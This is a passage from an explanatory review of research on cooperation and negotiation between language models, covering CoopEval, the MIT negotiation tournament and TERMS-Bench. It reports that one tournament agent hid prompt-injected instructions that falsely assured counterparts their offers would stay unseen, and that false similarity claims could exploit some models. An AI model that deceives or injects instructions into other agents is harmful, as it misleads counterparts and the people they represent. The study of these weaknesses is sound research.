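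In a later account, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers say their main aim was to build a community of researchers, and that learning which designs cooperate better came second. Loose measurement matters less for that aim, but in a survey after the contest, contestants complained that Elo ratings sometimes didn't match their idea of cooperation. They also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted the scores contestants had been using as a reference.

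## Social dilemmas between language models: CoopEval

Concordia relied on a language model to decide what the players' words had achieved. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead uses small games in which every combination of moves has a fixed payoff. It tests which mechanisms get self-interested models to cooperate by running four social dilemmas with and without them.

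The six tested models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Every possible combination of models plays each game three times, except where the rules call for changing partners. The models make more than 50,000 decisions in total. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own points and give the moves neutral labels such as A0, to make it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

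### The four dilemmas

The simplest game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives player A's points first and player B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of 2.

In the Public Goods Game, three players each have one point to keep or to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from its own contribution. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody does.

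In the Trust Game, an investor has already given $1 to a partner, whose business multiplies the money by four. The investor decides whether to add another $4, and the partner, without knowing how much the investor put in, decides whether to split the returns. If the investor adds the $4 and the partner splits the returns equally, each gets 10 points. But the partner always earns more by keeping everything, so a cautious investor holds back the $4 and each gets 4 points.

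In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, a seller can earn 6 by dropping to 4. The same incentive pushes prices from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2, where each seller earns only 2.

Tewolde and colleagues rescale the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A single model can score above 1 by exploiting its partners, but the average over all players can't exceed 1.

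The average score equals the share of cooperative moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, but not in the other two games. In the Trust Game, the players earn 20 points in total whenever the investor puts in the full amount, even if the partner keeps all of it, so the average is the same for fair sharing and exploitation. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the total is twice the lower price, so a seller who names 5 adds nothing to the score if the other names 2.

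### Four rules that can make cooperation pay

Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. Defecting gains one point now but loses one point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when this number is at least 1, so δ must be at least one half.

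In CoopEval, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a player can expect four more rounds. The models see only the last three rounds, but even with a three-round punishment, the defector would lose about 1.95 points on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512).

Under reputation, the players change partners every round and can look up a new partner's record. Strangers have to carry out the punishment, which makes the record harder to interpret. If Alice defects against Bob because Bob cheated somebody else, a later partner who sees only her move may think she is a cheat. CoopEval therefore has two versions of this setup, one with a short record of the partner's own recent games and one with a long record that also covers the partner's past opponents.

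Under mediation, a player can delegate its move to a mediator whose plan is public. A good plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the partner delegates, a player then earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing alone. If the partner plays alone, delegating gives the same result as defecting, so a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

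A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose that a player who defects has to pay the other 1.5 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now half a point better whatever the other player does. CoopEval allows only whole-number payments. A payment of 1 would leave players indifferent between the two moves, so the smallest payment that works is 2.

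The models write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each model proposes one, all of them vote, and the proposal with the most approvals goes into the game. Ties are broken at random, and a contract takes effect only if every model signs it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the vote avoids a coordination problem, since models facing several similar proposals at once would otherwise have to guess which one the others would choose.

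Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the long record. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the two the models will reach.

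### Results

The table shows the average rescaled score in each game. The last column gives the overall average after a simulated selection process, explained below.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
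| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but it still kept its point about 80% of the time in the Public Goods Game.

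Contracts did best, mainly because of their large lead in the Public Goods Game. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, and the models nearly always signed the winning contract. Mediation did less well partly because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't reliably delegate to the winning mediator.

A group's average score can be high even when a contract leaves one player worse off, because payments between players cancel out in the average. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, the group averaged 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5. Qwen averaged 1.78, but Claude averaged only 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The size of Claude's loss is very uncertain, because its average has a margin of ±0.62 points.

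Repetition was much less effective when partners changed, and the longer record made it even less effective. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives outright, whereas models have to interpret a record. He adds that the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging records, and that another version of reputation might work better.

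A longer history can also hurt cooperation when the partner stays the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round but only 25% when shown 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated every time with either history, so not all models have this weakness.

Which mechanism helps most also depends on the kind of game. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. This is a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma, since neither player gains by abandoning a partner who goes for the stag. Contracts worked best in the dilemmas but helped least in the Stag Hunt, where the models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96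 with the short reputation record.

### Selection and ranking

Users may switch from models that earn little to ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more become more common. They start with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiply each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where payoff is the model's average payoff against the current population, and then rescale the shares so they add up to 1.

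Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other half always defects. The defectors earn one more point on average, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by about 10% per step. After 50 steps, less than 1% of the population cooperates. Under the 1.5-point contract, cooperators earn half a point more than defectors, and after 100 steps they make up more than 99% of the population.

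Without a mechanism, selection lowered CoopEval's average from 0.07 to 0.02, because it removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose almost to 1. Some models did well at first because of the models they were playing with. In one simulation of the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen began with the second-best payoff and ended with the second-worst.

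The simulation only recalculates the models' shares from payoffs already recorded, so no model learns or changes its behaviour. The result also depends on the starting population. Suppose some players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, while the rest are conditional cooperators, who cooperate until the other player defects and then never cooperate again. With an 80% chance of another round, a defector averages 1.4 points per round against a conditional cooperator and 1 against another defector. A conditional cooperator averages 2 against another conditional cooperator and 0.8 against a defector. Conditional cooperation therefore spreads only if more than a quarter of the population starts with it, and below that share the defectors take over. CoopEval's result is encouraging, but it comes from an equal starting mix of six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit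 the others.

Tewolde and colleagues rank the models using deviation ratings. In this method, hypothetical users each choose a model to play on their behalf, and a coordinator recommends a random combination of choices. The recommendation is stable, or a "coarse correlated equilibrium", if no user would do better on average by ignoring it and always choosing one particular model. The method finds the recommendation that users would lose the most by ignoring. It then ranks a model higher the less a user would lose by switching to it.

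Adding copies of a model doesn't affect these ratings. This is useful because the two Gemini versions behave alike, so a simple average would give double weight to how well a model did against Gemini. The Gemini models did best overall, but the differences at the top are small. Under mediation, their average ranks were 2.4 and 2.8 out of six, followed by Claude at 3.0, GPT-5.2 at 3.5, Qwen at 3.8 and GPT-4o at 5.5.

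### What a cooperation rate shows

Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, so a high score is not a sign of good character. Under that instruction, the correct play is to defect in the unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate under a well-written contract.

The models' explanations support this reading. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' written reasoning for 15 possible justifications. The most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium, while a dislike of inequality and a wish to follow social norms almost never appeared. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model works out what the rules reward. A model that cooperates because the rules reward it would probably defect once the contract lapsed.

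This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice, and the judge was one of the models in the test. Some choices also look poorly calculated. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was best but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with short records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer future gives players more reason to cooperate. Some audits keep the payoffs fixed and vary how the partner behaves, which is a better way to look for a disposition.

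The score also excludes effects on anyone outside the game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers "cooperate" by keeping their price at 5, at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms like those in CoopEval could also support collusion.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Several experiments suggest that it does. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies with and without explicit reasoning. Its Public Goods Game had four players and doubled the pool. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round.

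| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma, without | With | Public Goods Game, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the Public Goods Game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15. This comparison isolates reasoning better, but the steps, which GPT-4o wrote, may themselves have encouraged defection. In one example, the last step was to ensure self-interest.

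Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o gradually cooperated less, and both models ended up with fewer points than members of groups without o1. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games.

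However, reasoning didn't always go with defection in the table. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated while using it. In CoopEval, the newer models without reasoning defected in the unmodified games, as the reasoning models did. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on reasoning text, including those that answer immediately.

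Reasoning also did little harm where the rules rewarded cooperation. Under repetition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. Under mediation, it scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it. The o1 groups had less reason to cooperate, because Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat. The results fit the narrower claim that reasoning makes many models follow the stated incentives more closely, which lowers cooperation when those incentives reward defecting but not necessarily when they reward cooperating.

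### Telling a model how similar its partner is

In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the incentives themselves are debatable. They told nine models playing a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma how similar their partner's reasoning was to their own, as a score from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a model treats a score of s as the chance that its partner will make the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Philosophers who favor evidential decision theory accept this argument, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Those who favor causal decision theory reject it, because the choice doesn't affect what the partner does, and defecting earns one more point whatever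 the partner does.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, where some of its answers included the argument that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is best. GPT-4o chose largely at random. When Kundu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash more room to reason, it still cooperated, but switched more sharply near the 50% threshold. This is further evidence against a simple link between reasoning and defection.

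The models also responded to the size of the reward. When mutual cooperation earned 5 points instead of 2, and a lone defector's payoff also rose by 3, the threshold in the calculation fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%.

Other results look less like calculation. Gemma 4 stopped cooperating in nearly all cases when Kundu and colleagues described the same partner as 20% different instead of 80% similar. They also told the models where the similarity score supposedly came from. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the source was meaningless, such as a comparison of random coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these meaningless scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. A false claim of similarity could therefore be enough to exploit some of these models.

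Finally, Kundu and colleagues measured how similarly the models answered questions from existing benchmarks, and told them these similarity scores before they played one another. Scores based on very hard exam questions led to almost no cooperation, with an average payoff of 1.02. With scores based on moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, about 73% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. When the models judged each other's similarity themselves, the best version got 80% of the way.

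Kundu and colleagues rank these results alongside CoopEval's, with the best version equal to contracts. But they compare scores from the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games, and under mediation, three of those games have lower scores than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, mediation reached 83% and contracts 84%, both slightly above the best similarity score, although the two studies used different models.

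## Negotiation between language models: the MIT tournament and tests with a known counterpart

CoopEval's models settled on a contract by voting. In a negotiation, the two sides have to work out the terms themselves by making offers and arguing, and sometimes one walks away. Each side usually hides its limits and priorities from its counterpart. This makes results hard to judge, because an agent that gets little may have bargained badly, or its counterpart may have had little to give.

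### Measures of a deal

Suppose a seller needs at least 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay at most 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a surplus of 40 to divide. At a price of 75, the seller gains 15, which is 37.5% of the surplus, and the buyer gains the other 25.

The simplest measure is the deal rate, the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement. An agent's share of the surplus measures how well it did. If an impasse counts as zero, an agent's average share is its deal rate multiplied by its average share in completed deals. An agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gets 40% of the surplus in each deal averages 36%, as does an agent that reaches a deal in 60% and gets 60% of the surplus in each.

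A high deal rate isn't always good. If the buyer can pay at most 55 and the seller needs more than that, any deal leaves at least one side worse off than walking away. A careful test therefore includes some negotiations that should end without a deal and scores them separately.

Joint value is the total that both sides gain. In the bicycle example it is 40 at any price between the limits, but with several issues it depends on the terms. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have to settle the rent and the length of the lease. Winning on rent is worth 10 points to the tenant and 4 to the landlord, and winning on the lease is worth 4 to the tenant and 10 to the landlord. If they split each issue in half, each side gets 5 + 2 = 7 points. If the tenant wins on rent and the landlord wins on the lease, each gets 10. Negotiation researchers call this trade logrolling.

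The distance from the Pareto-efficient set measures how much a deal wastes. On a graph of the two sides' scores, it is the straight-line distance from the deal to the nearest efficient one. If the tenant and landlord can divide each issue in any proportion, a deal worth 7 points to each side is about 3.9 points from the nearest efficient deal, which gives one side 8.4 and the other 10.6. The distance is zero for the trade worth 10 to each side, but also for a deal in which the tenant wins both issues and the landlord gets nothing. The measure therefore can't be used to detect one-sided deals.

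Testers can also ask how satisfied the counterpart is, for example with the fairness of the process. This matters most when the two sides will have to deal with each other again.

### The MIT tournament

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in February 2025 with 278 people from more than 40 countries. The journal PNAS has since published the study, as the university's business school announced in June 2026 (MIT Sloan, 2026).

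Entrants wrote a prompt in ordinary language instructing an agent that had to negotiate in any role. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as landlord and once as tenant, so it took part in 392 negotiations per scenario. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations in total.

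The organisers scored each agent on its own gains, the joint value of the contracts, its counterpart's satisfaction and how few messages it needed. An agent that reached no deal earned nothing in the furniture negotiations and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract negotiations.

The obvious comparison is the older Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), though its entrants build negotiating programs, whereas MIT's entrants only had to write instructions. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that ANAC established a widely used set of tests in which two agents with private preferences negotiate over several issues, mostly by taking turns to make offers. ANAC also had a league in 2026 for agents that negotiate on behalf of a simulated factory, and a pilot league for negotiation between people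 and agents.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewards agents for both the deal they reach and how well they deceive their opponent, while MIT's scoring rewarded agents for leaving a good impression. An agent that hides its priorities skilfully could therefore do well in ANAC's league and poorly at MIT, even if it got the same terms in both.

### What warmth and dominance were worth

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on how strongly it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy, and dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. The table shows the effect of 50 additional points on each scale, converted from the results in the 2025 preprint. Parentheses mark effects that are not statistically significant.

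| Negotiation | Average deal rate | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

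Warm agents earned more than cold agents because they reached more deals, although their terms were usually slightly worse. Dominance helped agents get better terms for the chair and the job, but its effects were small.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that ratings of warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of the variation in what an agent earned from one negotiation to the next. Single negotiations vary a great deal, mainly because some end in impasse, so this low percentage doesn't show that warmth is unimportant. Agents' averages over hundreds of negotiations vary much less. The preprint's figures imply that the two ratings account for about a quarter of the differences between these averages in the contract negotiations, and about a tenth in the chair negotiation.

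In the preprint's main analysis, dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four scenarios. It was linked to impasse only indirectly, because dominant agents had longer conversations and longer conversations more often ended in impasse. Press coverage of the study drew a stronger conclusion. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writes that aggressive agents were more likely to drive a negotiation into impasse. MIT Sloan gives the example of an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness, and which other agents often walked away from. This agent was presumably cold as well as dominant, so its failures can't show which trait was responsible.

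The advantage of warmth also depends on how many points an agent gets without a deal. In the rental negotiation, an agent averaged about 2,700 points from a deal and got 500 from an impasse, so reaching more deals helped a lot. By the preprint's figures, 50 points of warmth would no longer benefit an agent if an impasse were worth more than about 2,300 points, assuming that the agents behaved the same way. Jared Curhan, a co-author of the study, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

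Most of the tournament's measures depended heavily on the deal rate. The joint value of completed employment contracts had a standard deviation of only about 87 points around an average of nearly 4,300, so an agent's average joint value mostly reflected how often it reached a deal. Satisfaction also depended on reaching a deal. In the rental negotiation, it averaged about 5.6 after a deal, with little variation, but 4.4 when impasses were included.

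The satisfaction ratings came from the AI counterparts. To check such ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of earlier negotiations that involved people and predict how satisfied each person had been. The predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own ratings, and so accounted for about a third of the variation.

The study also can't establish that warmth caused the better results, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have given better advice in other ways. A stronger test would add or remove the friendly instructions and leave the rest of each prompt unchanged. Entrants apparently didn't expect warmth to help, since those who competed in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant for the second, after getting feedback on the first.

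Some of the most successful agents relied on other tactics. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to analyse its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the other model in an ordinary message. It asked counterparts to list their opening, middle and final offers, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answer. This made Inject+Voss one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Its success reflects GPT-4o-mini's weakness as much as bargaining skill, since a model that ignored the request wouldn't have revealed its offers.

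### Skill and the luck of the field

A tournament can't fully separate a negotiator's skill from its luck in opponents. In the MIT round robin, every agent faced the same opponents in both roles, so none benefited from an easier draw. But the mix of opponents was still partly a matter of chance.

Suppose two agents bargain separately with the same pool of opponents, over a surplus of 40 in each negotiation. The first agent always demands 30 and the second always asks for 20. Some opponents accept either demand, while the others refuse to take less than half. If 70% of opponents accept either demand, the first agent averages 21 and beats the second, which always gets 20. If only 60% do, the first agent averages 18 and loses, even though both agents negotiate exactly as before.

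Vaccaro and colleagues found that the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, which is good evidence that random variation between conversations didn't decide them. A different set of 197 entrants could still produce a different ranking, and more rounds against the same opponents wouldn't rule that out. In the Concordia Contest, for example, MegaMind came first against the organisers' partners and last against the other finalists.

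A tournament also gives little information about why a negotiation failed. If a seller who needs at least 60 and a buyer who can pay up to 100 don't agree, the organisers know the pair wasted a surplus of 40. But they don't know whether the buyer would have accepted 80 in the next message, so they can't tell whether the seller gave up too early.

### A counterpart that the testers understand

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the opposing model with a program whose workings are completely known. The tested agent negotiates a single price as either the buyer or the seller. Its counterpart's type consists of three hidden properties: a limit, a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

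Formulas determine what the counterpart does, and a language model puts these decisions into words but can't change them. When the counterpart makes a new offer, it moves some fraction of the way from its last price towards its limit, with a little random variation. For example, ignoring that variation, a selling counterpart that starts at 100, has a limit of 60 and concedes a quarter of the remaining distance each time offers 90, then 82.5, then about 77. The fraction depends on the counterpart's type and on how the tested agent has been conceding. The probability that the counterpart accepts an offer also comes from a formula, and it rises with the counterpart's urgency and as the deadline approaches.

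The benchmark has six versions of the counterpart. They differ in how much they react to the agent's recent behaviour and in whether the tone of their messages reveals their stance. One version puts the agent under pressure and another behaves erratically. Each version appears in ordinary negotiations, in ones where the counterpart is in more of a hurry, and in ones where no acceptable price exists. Every agent plays the same 1,800 negotiations with the same hidden values.

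Zhang and colleagues also calculate a reference strategy, the best possible way to play against this program for someone who knows its formulas but not its hidden type. The table shows some of the 13 models they tested and two simple rules that concede a fixed percentage of the distance to their own limit with each new offer. The first three columns cover only negotiations where a deal was possible.

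| Agent | Deal rate (%) | Share of surplus in completed deals (%) | Share of surplus overall (%) | Result as % of reference strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 72.1 | 68.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
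| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 36.3 | 18.9 | 22.2 |
| Rule: concede 30% | 99.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Rule: concede 1% | 92.2 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 31.3 |

The deal rate doesn't measure most of the differences between the newer models. Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6, but on a surplus of 40 it would get about 21, while Claude would get about 28. GLM-5.1 got the best terms when it reached a deal, but it closed fewer deals and broke an important negotiation rule in 1.3% of cases, for example by offering a price beyond its own limit. When no acceptable price existed, Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal in only 0.17% of cases, and the other models never did.

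GPT-4o-mini, which all the MIT entrants had to use, closed only about half of the possible deals and did worse than even the crudest rule. Many of the impasses at MIT may therefore have come from the model's limitations rather than the entrants' strategies. Warm agents did better at MIT because they avoided impasses, so warmth might help less with newer models that close almost every deal. Neither study tested this. The MIT agents also faced one another, while those in the other study faced a program that made steady concessions.

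All 13 models did worse when the counterpart's tone revealed its stance, even though extra information should in principle help an agent. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a warm tone led models to concede too much, while a threatening one disrupted their bargaining.

Zhang and colleagues also ask each agent to estimate the counterpart's type as the negotiation goes on. None of the newer models' estimates improved over ten rounds, and some got worse. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but got only an average share of the surplus, so more accurate estimates didn't reliably lead to better terms.

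To find out where an agent loses value, the testers repeat the negotiations with extra information. In one version, they tell the agent at each round how likely the counterpart is to be each type, given what it has done so far. In another, they tell the agent the counterpart's true type. Suppose an agent averages 20 points on its own, 22 with the probabilities and 27 with the true type, and the reference strategy averages 30. Of the 10 missing points, 2 come from poor inference, 5 from uncertainty that even perfect inference would leave, and 3 from failing to use what it knows.

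For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap was of this last kind. It didn't bargain much better even when it knew the counterpart's limit. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but closed the whole gap when it knew the true type. It even did slightly better than the reference strategy, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues calculated that strategy with rounded values. A developer could use these results to decide what to improve, which a tournament ranking doesn't allow.

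The main weakness of TERMS-Bench is that its counterparts behave only as its designers imagined. An agent could learn to exploit their formulas and then do badly against a person or another company's agent. Zhang and colleagues partly checked this by using price ranges for 831 real products from Amazon. The ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. But the counterpart's formulas hadn't changed, so this check didn't test whether the ranking would hold against different opponents.

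TERMS-Bench also rewards an agent for taking as much as possible. The two sides negotiate only a single price, so an agent that gets 70% of the surplus leaves 30% for its counterpart, and they can't make the kind of trade that gives the tenant and landlord 10 points each. The main score also doesn't include the counterpart's satisfaction, so a company that wants a long relationship with a supplier might sensibly prefer a model with a lower score.

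### Six parties and five issues

Larger negotiations leave room for such trades and for several parties to gang up on another. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues turned scoreable games, a classroom exercise for teaching negotiation, into a test for language models. Six agents negotiate over a project, such as building a tower, and have to settle five issues, each with several options. Each agent has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it needs, out of a possible 100.

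One agent proposes the first deal. The agents then make proposals in random order for 24 rounds, and the first agent makes the final proposal. The deal passes if at least five of the six agents, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum. The test also records how often agents propose deals below their own minimum and how often they reveal their secret scores.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tried to reproduce the results with more models. They reproduced one finding, that agents told to be greedy or to sabotage the negotiation made the outcome worse for the group.

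The claim that the test allows an objective comparison of models did not hold up. The replication ran three models on all five of the original games, and their relative performance varied from game to game, so the choice of game could change which model looks best. The comparison is also uncertain because Carrasco Pollo and colleagues use only 20 runs per game. If a model succeeds in 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 58% to 92%.

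The replication also casts doubt on how varied the games are. Users can easily change the scores and minimums, but all five original games involve a construction project. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could get other settings by removing words such as "project" from the prompt that generates new games.

The original code had several problems. If a model left out the marker separating its public answer from its private notes, the program showed the notes to everyone, and the test counted this as a leak of secret information. Most of the leaks in the replication came from this problem, so a model that was only bad at formatting could look unable to keep a secret. The evaluation program also lowered the first agent's minimum by 10 points, though the main description of the test didn't mention this rule. If the first agent's final proposal was invalid, the program used its last valid one instead.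 These last two problems could make models look more successful than they were.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added measures of fairness because a deal can pass while one agent gets almost nothing. Suppose one deal gives all six agents 60 points, and another gives five agents 70 and the sixth only 10. Both total 360 points, but in the second deal the lowest score is 10 instead of 60, and the product of the six scores, a measure similar to the one used in the Nash bargaining solution, is almost two-thirds lower. A test that counted only successful deals or total points could give both groups the same mark.

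### Commitments that can't be withdrawn

In all of these tests, an offer binds nobody until the other side accepts it, and the first agreement ends the negotiation. Real negotiations between many parties often proceed through a series of smaller deals. Benac and colleagues interviewed professional frontline negotiators and built a benchmark around this pattern. In each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes that they both commit to certain actions. If the partner accepts, neither can take back its commitment. The players score points only at the end, according to which goals their combined commitments achieved.

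Suppose three towns want a flood barrier that is worth 10 points to each. The barrier works only if all three commit to building a section, and each town loses 3 points by building its own. Only two towns can make a deal at a time. If the first two commit and the third then joins, each town ends up with 7 points. If the third never joins, the first two can't withdraw and lose 3 points each. If each section instead provided a third of the benefit, the first two towns would each be 3.7 points ahead after their deal, so they would take much less risk.

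Benac and colleagues compare several ways for a player to judge a half-finished set of commitments. A short-sighted player considers only the commitments' current value, and would turn down the first deal for the all-or-nothing barrier because it leaves both towns worse off. An optimistic player assumes the goals it likes will be achieved anyway, so it sees mostly the costs of committing and may also refuse. A pessimistic player expects that others may bring about some harmful outcomes whatever it does, and is more willing to accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

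None of these methods was best in every kind of game. Their ranking depended on features such as how far the players' interests conflicted and how many goals were all-or-nothing, so Benac and colleagues warn against comparing scores between versions of the test with different rules. No method was best throughout their games based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise, either.

These players were planning and learning programs, not language models in conversation, and they all knew one another's preferences. The results therefore don't show how well a language model would handle binding commitments. The main score is the sum of all the players' gains compared with no negotiation, so it can be high even if one player ends up worse off, as can CoopEval's group averages.

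## Agents trading goods and sharing code: Project Deal and CooperBench

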